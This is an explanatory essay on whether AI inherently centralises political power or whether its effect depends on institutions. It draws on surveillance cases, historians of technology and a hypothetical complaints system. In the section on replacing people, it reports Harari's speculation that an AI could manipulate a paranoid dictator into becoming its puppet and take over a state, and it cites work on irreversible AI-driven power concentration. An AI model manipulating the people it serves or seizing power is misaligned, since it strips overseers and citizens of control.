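# Can decentralising design stop AI from centralising power? The argument that any technology can serve an autocracy, and the historical evidence

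## What it means for a technology to centralise power

Political thinkers have long asked whether machines concentrate power or spread it, and artificial intelligence has revived the question. Many people hold that AI concentrates power by its nature. Some answer that engineers can design it to spread power instead. Others argue that no technology is inherently centralising or decentralising, that any technology can strengthen an autocratic government, and that the effect depends on the institutions that adopt it.

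On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist who faced prison for peaceful protest. The metro police's anti-extremism unit found pictures of the ride on a public Telegram channel, pulled footage from station cameras and identified him. Officers arrested him a week later at a metro station and, by his account, told him that facial recognition cameras had recognised him. A district court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for failing to give notice of a demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) that a government decree gave the Federal Security Service access to the metro's security data, and that by 2022 the city ran live facial recognition on more than 220,000 cameras. The network now has more than 287,000, according to an equipment-company executive whom Polina Krachun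 (2026) quotes in *Нейросети наблюдают за парками и музеями*.

The city defends the cameras as a tool against crime. In Vesti.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*, its mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, credits facial recognition with catching more than 30,000 offenders. The figure comes from a politician and appeared in state media during an election campaign. Even if it is accurate, the same cameras that help find car thieves can also be used to find protesters.

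Now suppose that an elected city council owns the same cameras. Police need a judge's order before they search for a face, the system deletes footage unless it bears on a serious crime, an independent body checks the searches, and anyone arrested can challenge the search in court. The United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights recommended much of this in 2020, but discouraged any use of facial recognition at protests. The Strasbourg judges ruled against Russia but did not prohibit the technology. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads the judgment as leaving room for police to use it under detailed rules and adequate safeguards. The two cities have the same cameras and software, but they differ in who may search, for what purpose, and who can stop them.

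### Terms

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Power is *centralised* when the ability to make and enforce decisions over others shifts to fewer people or bodies. So a technology can make a government more effective without centralising power, if the same voters, councillors and judges still share the decisions. Power can also move from one group to another without becoming more centralised. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives two examples of power moving between groups: the printing press helped move it from the church towards city merchants, and factory machines moved it from landowners to capitalists. Neither example shows whether fewer people held power afterwards.

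Stead and Hobbs focus on the much narrower "extreme" case, in which AI lets a small group disempower most people and nobody can contest or reverse the result. Centralisation in the ordinary sense includes much less extreme cases, such as a police force that can pick one man out of a metro crowd when no judge can stop it.

In an *autocracy*, voters cannot remove the rulers in free elections and independent institutions cannot constrain them. The term describes a type of government rather than a type of conduct, so a democracy can use a tool autocratically and remain a democracy. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) studies authoritarian practices wherever they occur, and finds features that enable them in AI systems in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands as well as in Russia and China.

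*Integration choices* are decisions about who owns a technology, who may alter it, where its data goes, which laws limit it and which institutions it is connected to. *Decentralising design* means building a technology so that many parties share its use, alteration or control. The two overlap because designers make some integration choices in advance. For example, cameras that store footage on the device leave less for a ministry to collect than cameras that stream it to a central server. But a ministry can still order a new server later, and the designer will probably have no say in that decision.

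Anyone asking whether a technology centralises power also has to specify whether they mean the power of the state, of companies, or of both together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates corporate concentration, which comes from advantages in data and computing hardware, from state concentration, which grows through surveillance and automated administration. Reducing one can increase the other. Antitrust law breaks up private power by giving a public authority more power, and loosening that law to free the market can let a few firms dominate it.

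### Four things that can be concentrated

Ownership is the most visible form of control that a few parties can have over a technology, but there are at least three others: the ability to use it, the ability to modify it, and the authority to decide what people do with it. A party often has some of these without the others.

Anyone may run Linux, the open-source operating system, for example, and change their own copy, but its founder, Linus Torvalds, has for decades had the last word on what enters the main version. Similarly, releasing an open-weight AI model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, lets anyone with enough hardware modify it, but that hardware comes from a market in which Nvidia made 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026.

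Physical dispersal is also a poor guide to whether a technology centralises power. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, separated three questions in a 2017 essay, *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, which FEE republished. He asked how many computers make up a system, how many people or organisations control those computers, and whether both halves would keep working if someone cut the system in two. A content delivery network keeps copies of web pages on servers around the world, but a single company owns it. A blockchain runs on many machines with many owners, but all of them must agree on one ledger. Buterin's second question comes closest to the authority to decide, and it matters most for power.

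Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, wrote in the P2P Foundation's *What to do once you admit that decentralizing everything never seems to work* (2018): "No system is simply decentralized, full-stop." Anyone who uses the word should therefore specify which feature is decentralised. In *Decentralization*, Schneider (2019) goes further and argues that decentralising one part of a system consistently coincides with centralisation in another. His evidence is a survey of cases from politics and computing, which shows that the pattern is common but not that it always holds. He also doubts that "recentralisation" is the right word, because in many of his cases the centre never disappeared but moved elsewhere while people talked about decentralisation.

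The licence-plate cameras of Flock Safety, a private American company, show that a surveillance system can be decentralised in ownership and use and still give central government more power. Sania and colleagues call it the most fragmented of the six systems they examined. The cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities, and the customers, who include businesses and homeowners' associations, own the data their cameras collect. But federal agencies can get round state laws restricting such data through informal sharing with police. Police users must log a reason for each search, but investigators have found that the entries are often too vague to audit, and the company cannot detect abuse by its users. No one is in a position to dismantle the network because responsibility for the whole of it is unclear.

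Amsterdam, by contrast, built its welfare fraud detection algorithm, SlimmeCheck, in-house, tested it, and found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others. After a series of bias audits, city officials shut it down. The municipality had sole control of the system, but it answered to auditors and an electorate. Schneider thinks people should ask whether a system is accountable before they ask whether it is decentralised, and these two cases support him. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a similar position on AI in general, that neither concentrated nor widely diffused access is automatically safe. Centralisation still matters, though, because an official who answers to voters this year may not next year, and a system that only one office controls will then serve whoever holds that office.

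### Four claims that people confuse

The statement that "technology is neutral, it depends how you use it" can mean several things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Every technology has some integration that helps an autocracy | A technology that no autocrat could turn to any use |
| Malleability | Every technology also has a feasible integration that spreads power | A technology with no such integration |
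| No lean | Over the likely integrations, the average effect on concentration is about zero | A fair count of likely integrations whose average is clearly above or below zero |
| Design guarantee | Designers can choose a design that spreads power under every likely integration | A likely integration that concentrates power, for each design on offer |

An invented example separates them. Suppose that a technology adds 2 units of concentration in 70% of the cases that are likely to occur and removes 1 unit in the other 30%. Its *lean*, the average effect over likely integrations, is

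0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1.

Nearly a third of the technology's likely integrations spread power, but overall it leans clearly towards concentration. At these effect sizes, the concentrating cases would have to fall from 70% to a third of the total before the lean disappeared. Nobody has a real unit of concentration, and historical evidence can show the direction of a lean more easily than its size. But the arithmetic shows that a technology can be used to spread power and still concentrate it overall.

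The lean also depends on who adopts the technology. If the same cases were split evenly between autocracies, where 90% of integrations concentrate power, and democracies, where 50% do, the overall figure would still be 70% and the lean 1.1, but the lean would be 1.7 in the autocracies and 0.5 in the democracies. A single average can therefore hide the fact that a technology mostly strengthens whoever is already in charge. This matters because, by 80,000 Hours' count, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

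The claim that a technology can serve an autocracy is nearly trivial. An autocrat has an army to supply and taxes to collect, so better boots and better arithmetic both help him. It is hard to think of a technology that is useful to people in general but useless to a government. Because the claim is true of almost any technology, it can't show that a particular one has no tendency to centralise or decentralise power. It would be true of a technology that concentrated power in 1% of cases and of one that did so in 99%.

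People still confuse these claims. In Axios' *Artificial intelligence is giving tyrants a brand new advantage* (2018), the neuroscientist Nicholas Wright argued that AI does not clearly favour democracy or autocracy, first because both kinds of government have harnessed radical new technologies before. That supports malleability but doesn't settle whether a technology leans towards one of them, because one may have gained far more than the other. His other reason, that vast new systems of autocratic control will be costly to run, is more relevant to his conclusion, since cost affects which integrations are likely.

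Case studies are similarly limited by how their cases are chosen. Sania and colleagues chose six systems used for surveillance, policing or similar control, and looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving features that might counteract them to later work. Their cases show that such practices occur under very different governments and system designs, but not how often AI enables them, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. Estimating AI's overall tendency would require a sample that also included ordinary deployments.

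The design guarantee covers only likely integrations, so the common objection that a dictator could use a decentralising design anyway defeats the guarantee only if such use is likely. Suppose that a new design cuts the share of concentrating cases in the example from 70% to 20%. The lean becomes 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so the technology now spreads power on average. The design is therefore worth having, even though the guarantee still fails because a one-in-five outcome is likely on any ordinary reading. If a better design cut the share to one in a thousand, the guarantee would hold, although a dictator could still use the technology.

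Catastrophes are an exception. If the bad case has a one in a thousand chance of happening, it would have to add 999 units to cancel the good ones. The irreversible takeover that Stead and Hobbs have in mind could be that large, so anyone who takes that scenario seriously has reason to worry about unlikely integrations as well.

How likely a technology is to centralise power also depends on where it is used. For example, cameras could encrypt their footage so that only a judge's key can open it. This would make secret political searches hard where courts are independent, but the same cameras would only add a formality where the security service can tell the judge what to do.

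There are four competing views on how these claims apply to real technologies. The first is that some technologies favour central control by nature. *Counterweights and Complementarities* (2026) argues that AI does, because it needs so much data and computing power. The second is that any technology can serve an autocracy or its opponents, depending on how people integrate it. Diamond takes this view of the internet and mobile phones in *Liberation Technology*, where he expects political organisation and strategy to matter as well as the tools. The third is that decentralising design can keep power spread out. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents could help do this if they work for their users instead of for a platform. The fourth is that competition between states and between firms decides the outcome, whatever the designers intended.

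## The view that some technologies favour central control by nature

People who hold this view rarely apply it to every technology. Even *Technology Centralizes by Its Very Nature*, an unsigned Mind Matters essay and one of the bluntest statements of the view, exempts shovels and knives, because buying a shovel does not enter the buyer in a database of shovel users. People who hold the view all believe that some feature of the technology itself gives it a tendency to centralise power, which would survive a change of owner, law or government. One could test this by keeping the technology the same, changing everything around it, and seeing whether power still moves towards the centre.

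### What a machine requires of the people who run it

The American writer Lewis Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, argued that whether a technology favours central control depends on how people organise work, which his word "technics" covers along with tools. Democratic technics is small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal power, and the craftsman or farmer stays in charge even when using machines. It is fairly weak, but it adapts and recovers well. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings combined writing, mathematics and irrigation with forced labour. Its first great machines were labour gangs, armies and bureaucracies made up of standardised, replaceable people.

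These human machines had weaknesses that limited the king. Villages resisted them, and even Rome found it prudent to leave conquered peoples a good deal of self-government once it had their taxes. One break in the chain of command could bring down the whole machine, and the people in it had their own purposes and sometimes disobeyed. Mumford thought automation had finally removed this dependence on disobedient humans. He expected the public to accept the result because the system shared out its goods so widely. Under this "magnificent bribe", as he called it, everyone could have food, transport, medicine and entertainment on condition that they wanted only what the system supplied.

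Mumford's history contains a plausible mechanism, but his division of technologies is weaker evidence than it seems, because he sorts them partly by who directs them. That makes it nearly true by definition that the authoritarian ones concentrate power. He also wrote that the danger to democracy came from a compulsion to control that is older than the wheel, rather than from any particular invention.

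In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", the American political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished designs that settle a dispute, such as a wall that settles who may cross a field, from technologies that require a particular form of rule or are strongly compatible with it. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), by the German sociologist Bernward Joerges, notes that Winner also asked whether the required form of rule applies inside the installation or to the society around it.

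Nuclear power is Winner's example of a technology that strictly requires central control. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), summarises the reasoning in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), writing that a reactor is so large, complex and dangerous that it needs hierarchical management, tight security and central control. Solar panels work at small scale, need less expertise and cannot cause a catastrophe, so they suit decentralised ownership without requiring it.

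A technology can require hierarchy among its operators without giving the state any more power over everyone else. A nuclear plant would still need guards and a chain of command if a ministry handed it to a cooperative. But France has drawn most of its electricity from reactors for decades, and its voters still remove governments. This counts against the stronger claim, which Joerges attributes to Winner, that a society cannot choose nuclear plants and preserve democratic forms.

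Most technologies require much less central control than a reactor does. Stanley thinks that broadcast television lends itself to despotic government and that the photocopier, which Soviet dissidents used to spread forbidden texts, is more democratic. But he adds that independent control and free speech rights can neutralise television's tendency, and that hidden marks linking a printout to a particular machine can neutralise the copier's. If a law or a small change to the machine can cancel these tendencies, they are real but weak.

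### The bridges on Long Island

Winner's example of a design that settles a dispute came from Robert Moses, who built roads, parks and bridges in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. Some 200 overpasses hang low over Moses's parkways on Long Island. Winner argued that Moses, out of prejudice, chose the height to keep buses off the roads and so keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from Jones Beach. If he was right, the overpasses continued to exclude people without any further orders from Moses.

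Joerges traced the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses and found that it rested on two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, recalled an instruction to build the bridges too low for buses. A regional planner described measuring a bridge with a yardstick and finding it eleven feet high at the kerb. Joerges knows of no earlier source for the motive.

The effect is even more doubtful. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran alongside the parkways. American parkways barred buses and lorries anyway, and Joerges found only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Jones Beach did remain largely white, but Moses gave another reason why poorer people stayed away. In 1951 he reported that an 80-cent one-way fare was driving low-income families to Coney Island.

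The bridges are a bad example, because the rules would have kept the buses out however high the bridges were. But they still help Winner's case in one way, because they made a cheap decision expensive to reverse, whatever Moses intended. A government can repeal a ban on buses quickly, while raising 200 bridges would take years and a great deal of money. *The Public Thing*, an essay on the politics of artefacts, accepts Joerges's correction but still holds that artefacts can have political consequences that nobody intended. Winner similarly thought that the most important cases involved no plot, only a technology that was bound from the start to favour some groups over others.

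Joerges concludes that the power of built things depends on who has the authority to decide how they are used, and only rarely on their form. One set of bridges cannot establish this, and he admits in a footnote that specific examples are hard to give. In a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), he denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account of Moses. His criticism of the bridge example does not affect Winner's argument about reactors.

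### Cost

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, the novelist George Orwell argued that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic.

A battleship needs heavy industry, so rebels cannot have one. Craftsmen almost anywhere could make a flintlock musket, and Orwell thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could still produce it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgarians and Moroccans could fight for independence, sometimes successfully. By 1945, he thought, only three states could wage war on a grand scale.

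Orwell allowed for exceptions, and the history of weapons only partly supports his rule. Even as he stated it, the rule makes a weapon's political effect depend on its cost, which can change. He wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state, or else plunged the world back into barbarism.

He also treats power among states and power within them as the same thing. Cheap rifles helped the Abyssinians resist a European empire, but Abyssinia was a monarchy, and keeping its independence gave its peasants no say in how it was run.

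### The case against AI, step by step

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave this view of AI its best-known slogan on 31 January 2018. Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018) quotes him: "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist." The saying has since been attributed to other sources, and *Counterweights and Complementarities* credits it to a 2023 podcast. In a talk transcribed in Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel at COSM* (2021), Thiel said that AI is centralised, starting with its computing power, though he thought there might be a return towards decentralisation and privacy.

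The full argument has four steps. Large developers can outspend small ones on compute. Whoever pools the most data builds better systems. Those systems make it cheap to watch a whole population. Finally, they replace the people whose cooperation a ruler used to need.

*Counterweights and Complementarities* cites a report that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, cost more than $100 million to train. A developer pays this once, however many people use the model. A cost of $100 million works out to $1 per user for a firm with 100 million users and $100 per user for a firm with 1 million, so the larger firm can charge less or put more into its next model.

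Current methods of training leading models physically require a great deal of hardware and electricity. But a trained model is a file, and copying a file costs almost nothing. If the developer publishes it, nobody else has to spend the $100 million again. Whether the developer publishes it depends on its business and on the law.

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Stanley thought that language models looked like one of Orwell's tanks, because only a few giant companies had the expertise, data and money to build them. By August 2025 he saw reasons to hope that they would end up more like muskets. More developers could build them, open models had a plausible path to the top tier, and compressed models could do useful work on local computers. He did not predict this outcome, but suggested watching whether training remains a form of "big science", whether people can run the models they want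 on their own machines, and whether open models stay healthy. A tendency towards central control that can shift this much in under three years depends heavily on the engineering and prices of the time.

However, the musket comparison leaves out the hardware that every running copy of a model needs. A citizen with a laptop and a ministry with a data centre may have the same file, but the ministry can run thousands of copies at once. Orwell said that a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is no answer to it, and a data centre may be an answer to a model on a laptop. Publishing models lets more people use and modify them, but it does not reduce this difference in scale.

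In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing information. A democracy spreads the work across many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates it in one place. In the twentieth century, nobody at the centre could process so much information fast enough, which he says is partly why the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one. AI can process it, and it learns better from more examples, so concentrating information might become an advantage. He imagines a regime that forces everyone to hand over their genome and health records, and whose medical research then overtakes that of countries that keep such data private.

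Arithmetic supports him on some questions, because pooling data does help, and it helps most with rare things. If a disease affects one person in a million, a database of a million people will contain about one case, which is useless for research, while a database of a billion will contain about a thousand. But if a disease affects one person in ten, the smaller database already holds about 100,000 cases, so the larger one adds much less.

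The law determines who may order people to hand over their records, and a government that can order everyone to do so already had great power before it used computers. Pooling also does not always require a single owner. Since 2017, engineers have used federated learning, which trains one model across many devices without storing their data centrally. Faster processing also cannot correct false reports. If provincial officials inflate harvest figures because they fear the ruler, an AI system that relies on those figures will plan for grain that does not exist.

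Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that pooled data has already reversed the internet's political effect (*Ian Bremmer expects the next wave of technological innovation to favour closed, consolidated political systems*). He is known for the "J-curve", which plots a country's stability against its openness. Closed autocracies and mature democracies are both stable, and countries in between are the least stable. He says that the early internet favoured citizens and open systems, but that the data economy that followed gave power to whoever held the largest datasets. That economy was built on surveillance, algorithmic nudging and network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join it). He expects AI to make both very closed and very open societies more fragile at first, and later to make closed societies more stable than open ones.

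The timing fits Bremmer's account, but it also counts against the idea that a technology's political tendency is fixed by its nature. The internet's basic design changed little while its political effects reversed. The larger changes were in who built services on it, how those services made money and what the law let them collect. Network effects alone do not produce a single owner. Email has them too, and many competing providers exchange messages through shared standards. Some of Bremmer's evidence is hardly technological, since the governments of Hungary and Turkey muzzled the press and politicised the courts without needing algorithms. He thinks the world can avoid the bad outcome if decentralised open-source models prevail. His example is a Taiwanese project to build a civic model on DeepSeek, which comes from authoritarian China.

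**Surveillance.** In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, a Spotmedia interview about his 2024 book *Nexus*, Harari says that Romania's secret police, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height. That was roughly one watcher for every 50 of the country's approximately 23 million people, but they still could not follow everyone all the time. Phones, cameras and microphones can now collect information about people, and AI can sort through it.

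Automatic recognition provides the strongest argument that some technologies favour central control by nature. It reduces the labour needed to watch each additional person under any constitution. The need for many watchers used to limit rulers far more than anyone else, so removing it helps rulers most.

But recognition software is useless without something to search, and access to that depends partly on the law. A protest group can buy the same software as the police, but it cannot demand the metro's footage or arrest anyone. As with the Moscow cameras, the effect depends on who may search and who can stop them, so weak courts do more harm when searching is easier.

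**Replacing people.** In his 2018 essay, Harari revives Mumford's worry about disobedient humans. He wrote that AI would probably always obey its human masters, and that people who lose their economic value might also lose their political power. In the *Nexus* interview he is less sure that AI will obey. He says the biggest threat to autocrats has usually come from their own subordinates, and a ruler who gives AI too much power might become its puppet. An AI would have to manipulate only one paranoid person to take over a dictatorship, he argues, while in the United States it would also have to deal with Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. *Will AI shape our political future*, Deccan Herald's review of *Nexus*, says AI has both advantages and drawbacks for totalitarian regimes.

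AI's effects are much less mixed for a dictator's subjects than for the dictator. If an AI system, or the technicians who run it, came to control the dictator, power would change hands without spreading more widely.

Laws cannot change whether machines are able to do the work of soldiers, police and clerks, but whose orders the machines follow depends on design and law. For example, a parliament could require two independent offices to approve any order to an automated police force, and engineers could build the system to refuse orders that lacked both approvals. But someone has to give a machine the ability to refuse, which human recruits already have, and in an autocracy the people who could do so work for the ruler.

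## The view that any technology can serve an autocracy, depending on how it is integrated

On this view, a technology's political effect depends on who decides how to use it. The argument has four premises, which its proponents often leave unstated.

1. A technology changes what people can do, but does not settle who may do it.
2. Those who already hold power have the most say over whether and how institutions adopt it.
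3. They fit it to their own purposes, and can absorb even tools that engineers built to escape them.
4. So the same tool strengthens autocracy in one setting and its opponents in another.

In June 2026, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues took this view of AI in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). They argue that AI's political effects depend heavily on the capacity of existing institutions, the strength of civil society and how a government adopts the technology. They think democracies face real risks but deny that autocracies gain automatically. Their main test case is China, where protests have continued despite some of the world's heaviest digital surveillance.

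They use "AI-enabled authoritarianism" to mean the work of a whole set of connected technologies, including biometric databases, internet filters and payment systems, many of them older than recent machine learning. This is realistic, but it also makes their thesis easier to defend, because if AI's effects include those of everything a government connects to it, those effects obviously depend on what the government connects.

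### What a tool leaves open

The best-known source for the argument is a lecture by the American historian Melvin Kranzberg. In *Technology and History*, Kranzberg (1986) presented his first law as a truism: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He meant that technologies often have consequences far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have different results in different circumstances.

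Kranzberg's example was the insecticide DDT. Western countries, which could afford slightly more expensive substitutes, banned it after learning that it damaged food chains. India could not afford them and had malaria to fight. Kranzberg cites World Health Organization figures that DDT helped cut Indian malaria cases from 100 million a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 to 1,500. The example supports his point that a technology's effects depend on context, but it concerns health rather than power, so it doesn't show that rulers can turn any tool to their advantage.

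Kranzberg did not think people could choose any outcome they liked. Another historian, Lynn White, had written that a device opens a door without compelling anyone to enter. Kranzberg answered that an open door is an invitation. He asked who decides which doors to open, whether the shape of the corridor then guides those who enter, and whether they can turn back. He admitted that historians did not know the answers.

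The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends a stronger claim, that artefacts contain no values and only their uses are good or bad. According to Miller's reconstruction in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt argues that if an artefact contained values, people could find them by examining it, and that they cannot. He sees a number for the height on a drawing of one of Robert Moses's overpasses, but nothing he could identify as racism.

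Miller replies that an artefact embodies a value if a function carries that value, the artefact needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. He mentions city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from sleeping on them. This test is useful but hard to apply, even to the benches, since a city could say that the bars help older people stand up.

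The integration argument does not need Pitt's claim. Miller also discusses sea dikes, which the philosophers van de Poel and Kroes offer as a clear case of an artefact that embodies the value of safety. Even if dikes embody safety, the technology itself does not determine who is protected. Whoever chooses a dike's route decides which villages it protects, and that decision holds for as long as the dike stands. So the first premise is more plausible for a kind of technology than for a finished installation.

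Miller's test also applies to software. A language model's ability to summarise text can be justified in many ways, so by this test it embodies few values. But if a ministry adds a field that scores each citizen's loyalty, that field has one obvious purpose, and the system is no longer neutral in any useful sense.

### Who decides what a machine is for

In the 1980s sociologists began to study how groups come to agree on what a machine is. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) uses the bicycle as its example. Young sportsmen saw the high-wheeled "penny-farthing" as a fast machine, and makers enlarged the front wheel to make it faster, since the pedals turned that wheel directly. Women and older men saw a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars when it hit a stone, so makers lowered the wheel and moved the saddle back for them. Pinch and Bijker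 use the term *interpretative flexibility* to describe how different groups understood one machine so differently that their views led to different designs.

The air-filled tyre shows how such disagreements can end. John Dunlop and its other supporters offered it as a cure for vibration, which sporting cyclists did not consider a problem. Engineers feared that it would slip on mud, and passers-by laughed at it. Then riders who raced on it beat everyone else, and soon no serious racer used any other tyre. The cyclists had accepted it as the solution to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible.

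If users can redefine what a tyre is for, a government can presumably do the same with an encrypted network or an open model. But a device's physical properties limit the uses people can choose for it. The tyre really was faster, and reinterpreting a slow one would not have won races.

The bicycle story also leaves power largely unexplained. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object that Pinch and Bijker's method treats the groups as equals who are all present when the design takes shape. In practice some groups never take part, and a researcher who identifies groups by asking those already involved who else matters may never notice who is missing. Klein and Kleinman want researchers to begin with the rules and resources that give some groups an advantage. This is close to the second premise, that those who already hold power have the most say.

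Kranzberg's fourth law, that nontechnical factors take precedence in decisions about technology policy, also supports this premise. Kranzberg cites the historian Thomas Hughes's comparison of early electricity networks. In Chicago a private businessman, Samuel Insull, pursued economies of scale. In Berlin and London municipal governments put their own authority ahead of efficiency and fell behind in building the most economical networks. Those in charge shaped the technology to suit themselves, but in this case their self-interest held back a large, efficient system, because people with power do not always want more centralisation, especially if someone else would be at the centre.

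The third premise is that rulers can absorb tools meant to escape them. The main evidence is the internet, whose political effect reversed, a change Bremmer blames on the data economy. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), the introduction to a journal's special issue, describes how researchers came to believe that the features they had expected to help dissidents were helping authoritarian leaders, by giving them cheap tools for preventive repression. An older example is radio in Germany, whose political effect changed when the Nazis took over the stations. Researchers found something similar in a democracy when they studied American city governments, where computers strengthened those already in charge. They called this *reinforcement*.

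### Two conclusions

The argument supports two independent conclusions. The first is that AI need not centralise power, which follows if AI strengthens a ruler's opponents, or the institutions that restrain him, in some feasible settings. The second is that decentralising design cannot prevent centralisation by itself. This follows from the premises about adoption and absorption, because a designer rarely controls what an institution later does with the design.

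The two conclusions are in some tension. If those who hold power always decide how a tool is integrated, and always do so to suit themselves, it is hard to see how the tool could ever help anyone else. The argument needs a further assumption, that in some countries power is spread across many independent bodies and none of them controls adoption alone. A parliament, a court and a newspaper may each adopt AI for its own purposes, and may check one another better as a result. This cannot happen where one office controls all three. The first conclusion is therefore much more useful to citizens of a democracy than to people who already live under an autocracy, unless the ruler's control over what people use has gaps.

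The word "can" in the third premise also limits the second conclusion, because a ruler who can absorb a tool may find it slow, expensive or embarrassing to do so.

### One complaints system, four ways

Suppose people in an invented country send public bodies 2 million written complaints a year, about potholes, hospital queues, bribes and evictions. An official who reads 40 a day for 220 working days reads 8,800 a year, so reading them all would take about 230 officials. A language model can read each complaint when it arrives, sort it by subject, identify 300 that concern the same building inspector, and link letters that share an address or a turn of phrase. The table gives four ways to integrate the same model.

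| Owner | Who can read the complaints | How long the text is available | Appeal | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior ministry | Ministry and security service, with names | Indefinitely | None | The ruler |
| Ombudsman whom parliament appoints | Ombudsman's staff; everyone else sees only totals | 90 days | A human rereading, then an independent tribunal | Complainants, parliament and the press |
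| Private contractor | The contractor, and officials through its software | As long as the contractor wants it | The contractor's help desk | The contractor |
| Residents' associations, each with its own copy of the model | Each association's elected committee | Each association decides | Members can replace the committee or leave | Organised residents |

If the interior ministry owns the system, the ruler learns which provincial officials are stealing, which autocrats often struggle to find out. He also learns who is organising. If forty tenants on one street send letters with the same wording, they have probably met, and whoever wrote first may have drafted the text. Some of the tenants may get their roof repaired, even as they become less safe. But if people learn what happens to their letters, they may stop writing honestly, and the ministry will then know less than it did before.

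With the same ability to link letters, the ombudsman exposes the inspector to parliament and the newspapers, and can report the number of complaints about him without revealing who sent them. The government may also become more effective, because ministers find out which offices are failing, but it does not learn who is organising the tenants.

The contractor's version moves power to a company. The firm chooses the categories for the complaints, keeps the text to improve its next product, and knows more than any minister about where the state fails. Once the government has dismissed the staff who read the complaints, it cannot easily change supplier. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* describes technology corporations as a "quasi-governing class" that holds political power without democratic legitimacy, and this contractor would be a small example. The security service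 might still get the complaints, through a court order or perhaps just an informal request.

The associations' version is the decentralising design. Where courts are independent, residents can use it to check the government's published figures and to bargain with landlords and councils. In an autocracy, the police can seize the associations' computers and use each archive as a list of local critics. The ministry can also run its own copy of the model on the letters that people send to public offices. The design still makes the ruler's task harder, because his police must raid hundreds of offices instead of searching one database, and some associations will delete their files before the police arrive.

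Changing one entry in the table can matter more than replacing the model. If the security service gets a login to the ombudsman's archive, the ruler regains most of the advantages of the ministry's version, even though the owner, the deletion rule and the tribunal remain. Sania and colleagues list the repurposing of administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment among the features that enable authoritarian practices. They also found that human oversight fails when the people who use a system ignore its procedures, so a tribunal would offer no protection if it approved every decision.

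Deleting letters after 90 days protects people even if the government changes. If a new ruler abolishes the ombudsman after ten years, he inherits about half a million letters instead of 20 million.

### Whether "it depends" predicts anything

The claim that any technology can serve an autocracy is nearly trivial on its own, so critics can fairly say that it guides nobody. Kranzberg's law has a similar weakness, and *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (Schatzberg and Vinsel, 2018) says that his own explanation hardly makes the law clear. Defenders of the claim can reply that the practical advice comes from the premises about adoption. A city councillor who accepts those premises will ask who can read the letters, and who can overrule that person, before asking whether the model is open or closed.

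An objection that is harder to answer is that no evidence could refute the view that a technology's effect depends on how it is integrated. Its supporters can cite integration as the explanation whether AI strengthens a dictator or weakens him. Klein and Kleinman find a similar fault in Bijker's later work on bicycles, plastics and lighting, saying that it reports which group or artefact succeeded without explaining why.

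The argument can meet the objection only if it can be used to predict which integrations will occur, and its second and third premises make this possible. New tools should mostly strengthen an office that alone controls their adoption, but this effect should be weaker or even reversed where several independent bodies share control. When control over a tool changes hands, its political effect should change soon afterwards, even if the tool stays the same. A technology that concentrated power equally under strong courts and weak ones would be evidence against the argument and for the view that some technologies centralise by nature. A tool that repeatedly weakened rulers who controlled its adoption would refute the premise that such rulers can absorb it.

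Sania and colleagues had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to vary greatly between types of regime, but they found such features in democracies too. This counts against the view that the type of regime alone determines whether a technology enables authoritarian practices. It fits the integration argument better, because most of the features they found, such as gaps in regulation and users ignoring oversight, concern how a technology is integrated.

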